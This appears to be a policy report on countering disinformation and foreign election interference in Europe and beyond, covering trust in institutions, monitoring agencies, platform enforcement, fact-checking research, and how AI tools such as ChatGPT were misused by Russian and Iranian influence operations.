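High trust in the media is a bad sign if the trusted outlets spread propaganda. Of the four Central European countries covered in *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies*, Poland had the highest trust in the media, which would usually be taken as a sign of resilience. But the Law and Justice party had turned the state broadcaster into what many on the left regarded as its mouthpiece. In Hungary, where the governing party's allies had bought up much of the press, about 60 percent of people got news from RTL Klub, a foreign-funded channel that stressed its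 independence. A Hungarian who distrusted the media in general but watched RTL Klub was probably better protected than one who trusted every outlet.

*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* concludes that high trust combined with political control of the media is associated with more exposure to disinformation. This is plausible, but its regression seems to show the opposite. Higher scores on the paper's media control measure mean freer media, so the regression associates trust with less reported exposure where the media are least free, and with almost no difference where they are freest. A likely explanation is that people who trust a propaganda channel don't recognise its false stories, and so don't report them. If so, the survey question underestimates exposure in the countries where misplaced trust does the most harm. The model also fits ten terms to 20 countries, so a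 few unusual countries could change the result.

The case for trust as a defence therefore depends on whether institutions deserve it, and that can change quickly. Slovakia's government closed the public broadcaster in 2024 and replaced it with a new one. A school that had taught pupils to rely on the old broadcaster would have had to decide whether to teach them to rely on the new one.

### Openness about elections and bad news

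In a 2021 experiment, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues had more than 13,000 Danes and Americans read about a new Covid-19 vaccine. Being open about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance, which governments are often tempted to offer in a crisis, did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

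Admitting mistakes involves a trade-off. An election authority that admits to losing 40 ballots gives anyone alleging fraud a true fact to use, and may lose the argument that week. But if people later remember the admission, they will find its next denial more convincing, as in the example of the Gothenburg voter.

Similarly, in experiments published in 2025, John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that reading about how officials keep elections secure raised people's confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud in the United States and Brazil. Statements from people whom doubters had reason to believe, such as politicians vouching for a result that went against their own side, had the same effects. An election authority can copy both measures cheaply. It doesn't have to predict the exact rumour, because one explanation of how officials check postal votes can answer many rumours.

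These experiments measured answers to survey questions. Nobody has tested whether such messages would get a losing candidate's supporters to accept a close result when the candidate is telling them it was stolen. Letting people watch the procedure, as Taiwan does by counting paper ballots in public, may do more than describing it to them, but the evidence for this is only one case and a good rationale.

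### Public broadcasters and Russian speakers in the Baltic states

States spend far more on public broadcasting than on any course or advert, but its effects are much harder to evaluate. *What a Human‐Centred Approach Reveals About Disinformation Policies* (Balčytienė, Dāvidsone and Siibak, 2025) cites comparative studies in which people trust both the media and political institutions more in countries where many people use public service media. A good broadcaster may create that trust, but people who already trust their institutions may also be more willing to pay for a public broadcaster and watch it. Finland's reliance on its public broadcaster, Yle, is sensible because Finns trust it, but the Finnish example doesn't show how another government could build a broadcaster that its public trusts.

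The Baltic states have the harder task of reaching people whom Russia already addresses in their own language. Russian is the first language of more than a quarter of people in Estonia and about a third in Latvia. Estonia opened ETV+ in 2015 to give Russian speakers a local channel to turn to when the Russian and Estonian governments gave conflicting accounts of events. At first, most kept watching Russian channels. ETV+ gained viewers during the pandemic and after Estonia blocked Russian channels in 2022.

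Those audience gains are not evidence of trust. Some people may have switched because their old channel disappeared, and people can watch a channel without believing it. Estonia also began moving Russian-language schools to Estonian in 2024, and in 2025 it ended resident Russian citizens' right to vote in local elections. It had security reasons for these decisions, but a viewer in Narva may judge the state by them more than by its television news. Any change in trust since 2022 reflects the combined effects of the war, the blocked channels, the school reform and ETV+.

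Balčytienė and colleagues accept that the praise for Baltic resilience may be justified, but say it is unclear which institutional or cultural arrangements account for it. They argue that the market reforms of the 1990s weakened social bonds and safety nets in all three countries. They also argue that policy should pay more attention to people who are poorly informed or hard to reach.

Estonia could test ETV+ directly and fairly simply by paying a random group of Russian speakers to watch it for three months. It could then ask them and an unpaid group whether they trust the election authority and believe some current true and false stories. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a similar experiment in the United States in September 2020, when they paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month and compared them with viewers they had not paid. The paid viewers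 learned different facts and changed some opinions, but most went back to Fox and the effects largely faded. A rougher test would compare Estonia with Latvia, whose 2023 national security concept called for public media to stop producing content in Russian from 2026, nearly the opposite of Estonia's choice. Surveys asking the same questions in both countries for several years could show whether trust among Russian speakers diverges between them.

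### Trust follows how institutions behave

Messages can add a little trust, but institutions lose and regain most of it through what they do. Gallup found that Icelanders' trust in parliament fell from about 40 percent in early 2008 to 13 percent a year later, after the banks collapsed. It was still below its earlier level ten years later. An information campaign could not have prevented this loss of trust, which no hostile state had caused.

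A 2023 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supports the same conclusion. Among people who felt they had a say in what the government does, 69 percent had high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22 percent of those who felt they had no say. This too is a correlation, and trusting a government may make people quicker to feel heard.

Burnham made a version of this argument in the speech announcing the British centre, which Jankowicz (2026) quotes in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*. He said people who are out of work or struggling with the cost of living are much more vulnerable to hostile influence, and that reducing inequality is part of the response. That may be right, but housing and jobs are worth having anyway, and a government that counts them as psychological defence will find it even harder to tell whether the defence works.

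Hostile operators can also exploit trust, because a fake report does more damage under a name that people believe. Alliance4Europe reports that in August 2026 a Russian operation called Matryoshka targeted Sweden's election with videos impersonating the newspaper Dagens Nyheter and the foreign news organisations AFP and DW. Someone can also attack the same trust by claiming that a genuine recording is AI-made. Readers are safer if they trust Dagens Nyheter enough to look for the story on its website, but don't trust a video just because it has the newspaper's logo. Schools can teach that habit, and newspapers can help by saying quickly and prominently which videos are not theirs.

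### When people distrust the programme itself

A psychological defence agency is a public institution, so it needs some of the trust it is supposed to protect. The British centre met opposition before it existed. Pryce notes that Nigel Farage, leader of the Reform party, called it a "Ministry of Truth" less than 12 hours after Burnham's speech. Two months later the accusation was still circulating online.

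Pryce calls the charge false because the government had not yet decided the centre's scope or powers. That is fair, but for the same reason the government could not show that the fear was unfounded. Jankowicz supports the centre and blames part of the reaction on the announcement, which left people to imagine what "detect, attribute and disrupt" might mean. She also thinks Burnham was wrong to illustrate the threat with Russia's promotion of far-right narratives. People on the right could easily conclude that the centre was aimed at them, whereas an example about voters losing their savings or their vote would have worried everyone.

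Jankowicz has experienced this before, as director of the US Department of Homeland Security's Disinformation Governance Board. The department announced the board in April 2022, suspended it within three weeks amid the same "Ministry of Truth" comparisons, and closed it that August.

One critic of the British plan, Hurfurt (2026), accepts in *Burnham’s disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship* that Russian troll farms are a threat but expects the centre's work to spread into domestic politics. His main example is the 77th Brigade, an army information warfare unit. The government had promised that the brigade's work was focused abroad, yet it was drawn into monitoring what people in Britain posted during the pandemic. Defence Secretary Wes Streeting has said the government is "not interested in policing domestic political dissent", but after the 77th Brigade there is little reason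 to rely on a verbal assurance. A law that let an outside body inspect the centre's files would be more convincing.

Programmes can also lose political support after they start. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026), the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations took steps to protect American elections from foreign governments, and the second Trump administration has rolled back many of them. In mid-October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. Days before the midterm elections, CNN reported that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. Drawing on interviews with nearly a dozen experts, CNN explained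 that intelligence officials were still tracking Russia, China and Iran, but cuts to federal programmes had made it hard to pass the information on (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026).

Those channels matter because local officials are often the most credible people to answer a rumour. In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone tearing up Trump ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The county's election board said within hours that it was fake, and federal agencies attributed it to Russian operators the next day. A county can recognise its own ballot envelopes, but it needs outside help to find out that a foreign network made the video or that similar ones are coming. It may never be clear whether the cuts changed anything in 2026, because it is notoriously difficult, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, to tell whether any influence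 campaign has swayed an election.

Warnings can do harm as well. Some foreign operations simply try to convince voters that someone has interfered with the election, a tactic the Council on Foreign Relations calls perception hacking. In July 2026 President Trump warned in a televised address that American election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack and accused China of trying to influence the 2020 election, without giving evidence that anyone had disrupted voting or miscounted ballots. A government that exaggerates a threat to the vote count can weaken confidence in the count as much as a foreign operation could. An agency should therefore say how many people an operation reached and whether it changed the count, even when this makes the agency's work look less urgent.

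### Acting on foreign behaviour instead of opinions

Defenders of these agencies answer the charge of censorship by saying that the agencies investigate how an operation works and don't police opinions. Alliance4Europe, which wants the British centre to work with its own network, argues that fake accounts, cloned websites and paid amplification can be found and removed regardless of their message. An analyst can establish that one office runs 300 accounts pretending to be Polish voters without taking a view on immigration. Pryce likewise wants the centre to investigate who is behind an operation, who pays for it, what infrastructure it uses and what else the same network is doing. He would exclude genuine speech of any kind.

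This is a good rule, but even its supporters find it hard to follow. Pryce's own list of hostile actors includes individuals who manipulate the public by "amplifying extremist narratives", and someone would have to decide which narratives are extremist. He also includes covert foreign funding of think tanks and street protests. To investigate that funding, the centre would have to look into British organisations whose members mostly hold their views sincerely.

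Behaviour also doesn't distinguish foreign from domestic actors, because both use the same methods. In Romania, Telegram groups coached people to game TikTok's algorithm for Georgescu, whose account gained 98 million views in under three months. Alliance4Europe says the manipulation was visible in the behaviour, whoever ran it. But real supporters also coach one another, and much of their activity would look the same in the data. At least one of the campaigns that helped him was traced to a mainstream Romanian party.

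British cases are just as mixed. After the riots that followed the 2024 Southport murders, only six of the 20 Telegram channels that spread the most riot content were based in the United Kingdom. The fourth-largest source for the Russian Pravda network's British site is a channel branded with the name of Tommy Robinson, a British far-right activist. His posts are domestic speech, but the Russian site's copying of them is foreign behaviour, so a centre could expose or block the site and leave the channel alone. The rule works fairly well here. It would be much less clear what to do if a foreign agency secretly paid a British channel to post what its owner already believed.

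An agency limited to foreign actors also often has to investigate an operation before it can know whether it was allowed to. Alliance4Europe found at least 29 coordinated YouTube channels that had used an AI video tool to publish more than 7,300 videos in ten months, and could not attribute them to any state. An agency that needs evidence of a foreign sponsor before it can investigate will miss operations like this, but one that can investigate whenever a foreign sponsor is possible can investigate almost anything.

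One compromise would be a short preliminary inquiry with a fixed deadline, limited to technical evidence such as shared servers, payments and posting times. If the agency found no foreign link by then, it would have to delete the personal data and pass any suspected offence to the police or the election regulator. It could also publish how many inquiries turned out to be domestic. If that number rose every year, Parliament would have evidence of the mission creep that Hurfurt fears. The centre could cite a consistently low number in reply to Farage, which would be more convincing than a minister's promise.

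## Do monitoring agencies, fact-checkers and volunteers stop influence operations?

Monitoring agencies, fact-checkers and volunteers sometimes stop influence operations, but usually late. Researchers can recognise a familiar operation within a day, and reading a fact-check makes people's beliefs more accurate. But platforms tend to act after a post has had most of its views, operators upload the same material again, and few people who saw a false story see the correction.

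Removing content, lowering exposure and changing minds are different outcomes. If Meta deletes an advert that 100,000 people have already watched, it has removed content but hardly lowered exposure. A newspaper that then explains to those people why the advert was false may change some minds without removing anything. Most published enforcement figures are for removals, because those are easy to count.

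### Six days in Sweden

On 18 August 2026, less than a month before Sweden's general election, the Russian operation Matryoshka posted at least six fake news videos on X. In *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, Nazari of Alliance4Europe and Smirnova of the German research centre CeMAS recorded what happened next.

| August 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18th | The videos appear |
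| 19th | The monitoring project Antibot4Navalny and Sweden's public broadcaster report on them |
| 20th | Another video calls Russian election interference a myth |
| 22nd, evening | The researchers' organisations send X formal notices |
| 23rd, evening | X refuses to remove the videos |
| 24th | The videos are gone |

Detection took a day at most, and attribution was also quick, because the Matryoshka operation has worked in much the same way since 2024. One account posts a video with a news organisation's logo, a second group likes and reposts it, and the accounts then go quiet. However, nobody has publicly identified the people who run the operation.

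The longest delay came between detection and notice. The researchers sent their notices three days after the public broadcaster covered the videos. They used the form that X must provide under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on platforms' duties. X refused to remove the videos about 25 hours later, then removed them the next day. Nazari and Smirnova blame X for the delay, but by their own dates, four of the six days had passed before the formal notice. X could still have acted without a notice, because researchers can track parts of the operation using data that X supplies.

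The form may have been the wrong tool, because it is for reporting individual posts as illegal. The researchers reported impersonation, and X answered that the videos did not count as "scams and fraud" in Sweden. Matryoshka is recognisable by its fake accounts acting together, which X's rules forbid whether or not any single video breaks Swedish law.

The delay probably did little harm. Individual posts showed between 133,000 and 211,000 views, but Nazari and Smirnova think much of that came from the operation's own accounts, and they found little sign of real Swedish interest. The videos attacked the governing parties, which trailed the opposition by about seven points in an Ipsos poll published on 25 August. After the vote on 13 September, the opposition's preliminary lead was narrow, so if anything the race had moved against the side Matryoshka was helping. Elections shift for many reasons,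 but the operation had no visible effect on this one.

Bluesky, a smaller network, now generally removes Matryoshka's videos before many people see them. Alliance4Europe's *The Masquerade Continues* reports that Bluesky had already acted against Doppelganger, another Russian operation, after researchers described its methods in January 2025. X and Bluesky therefore offer a rare chance to compare slow and fast enforcement against the same attacker, but the comparison requires a count of the real people who saw the videos on each network, and nobody appears to have made one.

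### When publicity helps the attacker

Matryoshka's operators want journalists to notice their posts. They tag news organisations in them, and they sent the Swedish videos directly to TjekDet, a Danish fact-checking site. *Russiske aktører blander sig i svensk valg med falske historier om statsministeren* (Engelbrecht, 2026) then described the false stories to TjekDet's readers and showed a screenshot of one. TjekDet had good reason to publish the article. Jeanette Serritzlev, a military analyst interviewed for it, did not find the videos especially sophisticated but feared that people would be less critical of something that seemed to come from a familiar newspaper.

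Whether such an article does more good than harm depends on how many people have already seen the fake. Suppose 5,000 real Swedes watched a video and a debunk reaches 500,000. If two in every hundred readers later remember the accusation but forget that it was false, the debunk has misled 10,000 people, twice as many as saw the video. If a popular influencer has already shown the video to a million people, the same debunk is worth publishing. Influencers sometimes brought Matryoshka's earlier videos much larger audiences, so editors can't simply ignore the operation.

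A sensible rule is to warn only those who need to know, such as the newspaper whose logo was stolen, until a claim has spread beyond the operation's own accounts, and then to answer it publicly. Nazari and Smirnova's organisations did much of this by alerting the authorities, parties and media concerned. They also advised Swedish civil society groups not to spend time checking the videos, because the operation seems to aim partly at wasting fact-checkers' time.

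Operators also use warnings as material for new stories. In late August, The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found a fake Euronews report claiming that Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson had lost 30 percent of his support by talking about Russian disinformation. Before a vote in Bulgaria, Kremlin-aligned networks presented the system for countering disinformation as censorship, according to DFRLab's *Kremlin-aligned actors targeted Bulgarian vote with EU interference claims* (2026). An agency that warns about every small incident gives operators more material.

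### What the platforms removed

In its November 2026 briefing on the planned British centre, Alliance4Europe argues that defenders can already detect operations but are too slow to disrupt them. Alliance4Europe tracks operations and reports them to platforms itself, so it is arguing for its own approach. Its figures are still useful, but some look different in the context of the reports they come from. The table also includes a Swedish network called Holiday, which the Psychological Defence Agency described separately.

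| Where | What monitors found or reported | What the platform did |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2025, X | 279 Doppelganger accounts | Suspended 4 in a month, 54 down about nine days later |
| Hungary, 2026, Meta | 1,739 items | Removed 73 percent |
| Hungary, 2026, Google | 15 adverts | Removed none |
| Hungary, 2026, TikTok | 105 accounts | Found no violations |
| Sweden, 2026, X | Matryoshka's videos | Removed them after six days |
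| Sweden, 2026, X | 8,505 accounts for hire | Acted on fewer than 1 percent |
| Sweden, 2026, X | About 1,200 Holiday accounts | Closed all of them |

The Polish figure of 4 accounts was correct on 5 April 2025. *Illegal Doppelganger Operation* (Nazari, Voltsichina and Kryvenko, 2025) found that 54 accounts were down by 14 April. X refused to act on another 95 posts, and an apparent fault in its reporting form kept the researchers from reporting the remaining 130 accounts. X's record was poor, but partly because it never received notices about those 130 accounts.

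Fact-checkers could have done little about this operation. The fake Polish accounts linked to 43 genuine articles from 13 Polish publications and added comments attacking the EU, Ukraine or the government. Many of the comments were opinions, so fact-checkers often had no false claim to rebut. The posts showed about 1.5 million views, but the researchers found only a handful of real Poles responding to them.

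In Hungary, Meta's 73 percent is a share of what one group of monitors reported. Most of that was political advertising, which Meta no longer allows in the EU, and for adverts alone the rate was 61 percent. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta usually answered in under a day, and in one to two hours on election day. The 15 adverts that Google left up promoted the Hungarian government's own "National Petition", so they show poor enforcement of an advertising ban rather than a failure to stop a covert operation. TikTok gave no reasons for its decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it investigated the 105 accounts properly.

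Meta's removals did not stop persistent operators. A Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures") ran 121 adverts for five AI-generated videos in one constituency. The videos promoted a small joke party and attacked the main opposition party, Tisza, probably to split the opposition vote. In 111 of 116 cases, when an advert ended, another for the same video started by the next day. Some of the adverts may have expired rather than been removed, as Meta's public records do not always distinguish the two. Either way, the page had at least one advert running every day for 50 days.

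The operators of another page adapted to the removals. When Meta took down some adverts for a war video as too violent, they replaced the opening shot of a helicopter being brought down with an expectant mother's ultrasound scan. Meta later began removing the video as political advertising, which no edit could prevent, and the operators went back to the original version and kept relaunching it.

The case of a third video, about a soldier and his wife, shows how little a removal rate can say about exposure. Meta removed all ten adverts launched on 24 February within four days. On the fourth day, a page created the day before launched one more advert for the same video. It ran for more than three weeks and reached 76,831 accounts, roughly the number of registered voters in the constituency. Meta had removed 10 of the 11 adverts quickly, an excellent rate, and the eleventh reached a constituency-sized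 audience. (Some of those accounts may belong to people who live elsewhere.)

A rough formula helps to separate removal from exposure:

share of exposure prevented = f × r × u

Here f is the share of an operation's posts that monitors find and report, r is the share of reported posts that the platform removes, and u is the share of a post's eventual views still to come when the platform removes it. If monitors find half the posts, the platform removes 73 percent of those, and 20 percent of their views are still to come, the removals prevent about 7 percent of the exposure. Removing every reported post would raise that to 10 percent. Removing the same 73 percent earlier, with 80 percent of their views still to come, would raise it to 29 percent. Relaunched posts lower all of these figures.

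This supports Alliance4Europe's emphasis on speed. The claim that detection is not the problem is much harder to support, because a list of detected operations can't show how many went unnoticed. Platforms publish r at best, monitors can only guess at f, and hardly anyone measures u.

Removing content also matters less if the audience was never persuadable. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Americans' exposure to the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts in 2016. One percent of the users in the study accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

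### The accounts logged in Sweden

The 8,505 accounts that Alliance4Europe logged before the Swedish vote belong to a commercial network run mainly from Benin and Nigeria. Alliance4Europe calls them fake, while Euronews' *Sweden's election buffeted by suspicious social media accounts* (2026) calls them suspicious, and its headline describes them as following Swedish political voices. An account that only follows a politician can make that politician look more popular without necessarily showing anyone a message, so the size of the network is a poor measure of how much Swedes saw.

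A network can survive for months if nobody removes its accounts. Researchers had found one around the Dutch election of October 2025, and Alliance4Europe (2026) reported that some of the same accounts were promoting pro-Russian posts in Hungary months later. If X deletes an account rather than a single post, the owner loses something that could have been sold to the next client.

X did close a whole network in one Swedish case, in summer 2026. Two weeks before the election, the Swedish agency, Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar (2026), described the network, Holiday, a partly AI-run group of about 1,200 accounts. Staff at the central bank had spotted the first accounts after taking part in an exercise led by the agency. The agency traced the rest and took the case to Sweden's telecoms regulator, and together they alerted X, which decided that the accounts broke its rules on coordinated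 inauthentic behaviour. The central bank's discovery is one of the few concrete signs that the agency's exercises help, although it is a single case reported by the agency itself.

The removal rate was therefore 100 percent, but the network had been operating since spring 2025, with a break of some months. By the time X closed it, it had produced more than 50,000 posts, comments and shares, and real Swedes had been replying to it. The agency has evidence that a state bought the network from a company in East Asia, but it named neither and had made no definitive technical attribution. X could close the network without one, though sanctions would have required it.

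Before the vote, the Psychological Defence Agency judged that Sweden's elections were not a priority target for Russia, partly because broad Swedish agreement on Ukraine left Russia less to gain. The agency does not appear to have published its own account of the election since, though it may still do so. After the 2018 election, three months passed before the country's Security Service said there had been no comprehensive foreign campaign, according to AP's *Swedish intelligence saw no foreign election meddling*.

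Sweden has tried to speed up responses to incidents discovered locally. The Swedish Government's *Protecting the 2026 elections* describes a permanent network that includes the Election Authority, the police, the Security Service, the Psychological Defence Agency and the telecoms regulator. Since December 2025, municipalities must also promptly tell the Election Authority about incidents that could affect the vote. The network could publish the dates each case was discovered, passed on, reported to a platform and closed, so that people could see which step took longest, without revealing how analysts found the case.

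### France separates detection from action

VIGINUM cannot order removals, so its results depend on others. For the local elections of March 2026, the government created a network of VIGINUM, the interior ministry, the media regulator, the campaign finance commission and others. VIGINUM gave platforms technical details of fake accounts, and the platforms decided whether to suspend them. The network published weekly bulletins on VIGINUM's findings.

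VIGINUM documented four foreign operations against these elections. Its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, described them to Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*:

- Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, copied the website of a candidate for mayor of Paris to misrepresent his programme.
- Matryoshka made fake news reports about the elections.
- Hydras Danbau, previously unknown, used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 websites to spread divisive stories and attack candidates.
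- Rokh Solis, also previously unknown, used fake websites and accounts to smear the left-wing party La France Insoumise and several of its candidates.

According to Dhiver, none of the four operations spread beyond its own accounts and websites, and together they did not distort what voters knew. She credits cooperation with platforms and the public exposure of the operations. She may be right, but VIGINUM was judging a response in which it took part, and the operations could also have gone unnoticed because their material was dull. The *Rapport sur la campagne des élections municipales 2026*, by the regulator Arcom, calls for making researchers' access to platform data work in practice. With such access, an outsider could check whether views by real people fell after VIGINUM contacted a platform.

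Separating detection from removal clearly helps protect free speech, because the officials who identify an operation cannot silence anyone. It also means VIGINUM can do nothing if a platform refuses to remove content. French officials praised the platforms' cooperation in March, but X's refusals in Poland and Sweden show that a government cannot rely on it.

The Rokh Solis case shows the drawbacks of waiting to publish. VIGINUM linked the operation to Israel through Hebrew characters in the data of some websites and the location of some accounts, and saw similarities with Blackcore, an Israeli influence company. It could not find out who, if anyone, had ordered the work. One of the targeted politicians asked in the Assemblée nationale when the findings would come out, and the party had been demanding them for weeks, according to franceinfo's *Faux sites, accusations trompeuses contre des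 candidats* (2026). VIGINUM published its full report on 11 June, almost three months after the second round, so voters had to judge the accusations without it. Naming the wrong country in an earlier report would have been a serious mistake, but an agency could say straight away that a set of websites is fake and say later who made them.

VIGINUM documented 259 cases of manipulation between 2021 and April 2026, of which 174 were linked to foreign interference, according to the Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan's *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* (2026). About a third of the cases had no established foreign link. These totals don't show how many operations VIGINUM missed or helped to stop.

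### Elves, StopFake and Cofacts

Volunteers, such as those at Taiwan's Cofacts, can act without a ministry's permission and sometimes see rumours that no agency can. Rumours on LINE spread through private chats that analysts can't search, but users forward some of them to Cofacts. A volunteer then marks the message as true, false or opinion and writes a reply with sources.

Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman compared Cofacts with two professional fact-checking services in Taiwan in 2023 and found that its volunteers responded faster and judged claims about as accurately. Its coverage is weaker, because it serves people who are already suspicious enough to ask. Someone who believes a rumour about a candidate is more likely to forward it to relatives than to Cofacts.

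Lithuania's elves respond to propaganda where it is posted, but no one appears to have measured how many accounts they have got closed or whether their replies changed anyone's mind. Experiments on replies in general suggest that they mostly help onlookers. Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga found that people who see someone else being corrected on social media form more accurate beliefs. The person corrected may react badly. When Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues had accounts reply to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, those users then shared news from less reliable sources and used more toxic language. Elves should therefore write for onlookers, particularly when the original poster may be a paid operator or a machine.

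Ukraine's StopFake is now a professional organisation that publishes in many languages. It traces stories to their source and shows where the pictures or quotations came from. In 2014 Russian television reported, without evidence, that Ukrainian soldiers had crucified a small boy, and StopFake challenged the report. Its archive is valuable to journalists and teachers, but most people who saw that report on Russian television probably never visited a Ukrainian fact-checking website. No published trial seems to have measured StopFake's effect on belief.

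Volunteer and non-profit groups also coordinate during elections. For Poland's 2025 presidential election, 28 organisations and 90 practitioners contributed to a joint assessment that drew on 20 incident alerts, according to DFRLab's *Election report* (2025). These numbers show considerable effort, but like the Swedish agency's count of course participants, they measure activity rather than effect.

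The best measurement of how volunteers affect exposure comes from Community Notes on X. Users write short corrections, and X shows a note under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that a note cut further reposts by almost half, but cut reposts over the whole life of a post by only about 12 percent. This implies that roughly three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared, so notes, like late removals, come too late to prevent much of the spread.

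### What fact-checks do to beliefs and votes

Fact-checks make people's beliefs more accurate. Nathan Walter and colleagues (2020) combined 30 studies and found an average improvement of 0.29 standard deviations. The Bihar course improved pupils' discernment by about as much, but they were tested weeks after the teaching, mostly on claims that were new to them.

Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some people read a false claim, others read it with a fact-check, and a control group read neither. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while the claims alone raised it by less than 0.07. Most of the improvements were still detectable more than two weeks later. Research has mostly not borne out earlier fears that corrections often strengthen false beliefs.

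The effects of other corrections fade faster. John Carey and colleagues (2022) repeatedly showed people in the United States, Britain and Canada fact-checks of false claims about Covid-19. The fact-checks reduced belief in the claims at first, especially among the people most inclined to believe them, but the effects had disappeared by later rounds of the survey. A recurring story, like the one about Swedish social services, probably needs repeated correction for as long as it circulates.

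Fact-checking can also make people more sceptical of true claims. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found this effect, alongside reduced belief in false claims, when they tested fact-checking and other common measures in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. A public broadcaster that runs fact-checks every evening should therefore also tell viewers which surprising claims turned out to be true.

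The people who most need a correction are unlikely to see it. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler combined survey answers with records of the websites that Americans visited during the 2016 election campaign, and found that fact-checks almost never reached people who had read the false article they corrected. In an experiment, everyone assigned to read the correction sees it, so the average effect there is a poor guide to the effect in a country where perhaps one in twenty of those misled will see it. If a fact-check lowers belief by 0.59 points among that twentieth, the average for everyone misled falls by about 0.03 points.

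Correct beliefs also don't necessarily change votes. In 2016, Nyhan and colleagues showed Americans a fact-check of Donald Trump's claims about crime. Many of his supporters accepted the correct figures, but their opinion of him did not change. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Oscar Barrera and colleagues showed voters misleading statements by Marine Le Pen about immigration. Official figures improved the voters' knowledge but did not undo the support she had gained from the statements. The researchers suggest that the correction helped her by keeping immigration in voters' minds.

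These results are less discouraging for an election authority than for a party, because an authority does not need to change anyone's opinion of a candidate. If a rumour claims that a polling station has closed, voters only need to hear and believe the correction while they can still vote there.

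## What does AI change about influence, and how large are its effects?

AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but nobody has shown that the extra output changes more minds. The largest measured effects come from conversation. In experiments, a ten-minute argument with a chatbot can shift people's opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than champion debaters manage. But such conversations seem to be rare unless someone pays people to have them. In the only long field experiment so far, a chatbot worked its arguments into eight weeks of everyday use and hardly changed its users' opinions.

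### Cheap content in any language

The 29 coordinated YouTube channels that Alliance4Europe could not attribute to any state are a good example of cheap production. According to New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026), they relied on InVideo, which automates video production. A typical video combined AI narration, stock footage and a synthetic thumbnail in a standard format, and a typical channel published about two a day. The figure of 7,300 videos in ten months seems to come from the same source, which counts "analysed data points" from videos, so the true number of videos may differ.

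Investigators have found many similar channels. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) describes partisan channels that reached millions of people before YouTube suspended most of them. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' front German-language political video network* (2026) reports 47 channels with more than 7.5 million views, on which artificial presenters discussed wars and German politics. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) reports the largest view count. Those channels mixed summaries of real news with invented events and did not tell viewers that the presenters were synthetic.

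These figures measure output and reach. A view doesn't show that anyone believed the video or even finished it, and one person who watches every evening adds hundreds of views a year. To measure the German channels' effect on opinion, researchers would have to compare viewers with similar people who had not watched, and nobody appears to have done so.

Many of the producers may not care what viewers believe, because they earn money from attention. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes an American business in which actors read AI-written scripts attacking Democrats, in nearly identical videos that reach millions. The videos could have the same effect on viewers as a foreign operation, but they would fall outside the remit of an agency like VIGINUM.

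Cheaper production also has a limited effect, because people do not gain more time to watch. Someone who watches ten videos a day will still watch about ten if the supply grows a hundredfold, so a new propaganda video has to displace something else, and most fail to. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a set of case studies by a company that analyses social networks, found that some AI-enabled operations rely mainly on mass-produced, low-quality posts that get little engagement. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told LAist in 2024 that AI helps operators with volume and translation but not with their main problem, distribution.

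For small countries, AI's ability to translate may matter more than the volume of text it can produce. An operation against Sweden no longer needs people who can write convincing Swedish, though it still has to get Swedes to read what it produces.

### The Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026

The operations that spread furthest put their effort into distribution. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. OpenAI named the Russian campaign Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

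The Russian campaign Dark Clark ran a research organisation, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its operators seem to have controlled it through an invented person called Mia Clark. Its real employees in the region apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was original research by these employees rather than AI text. The campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

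According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to create fake leaked documents, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material.

CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under the false names. The operators also posted AI-written comments in bulk on social media, but these seem to have attracted little attention.

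NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI looked into the campaigns' impact and concluded that stories placed in established media had reached wider audiences than those spread by fake accounts. AI made the articles in established media quicker to write, but they reached readers because editors accepted them.

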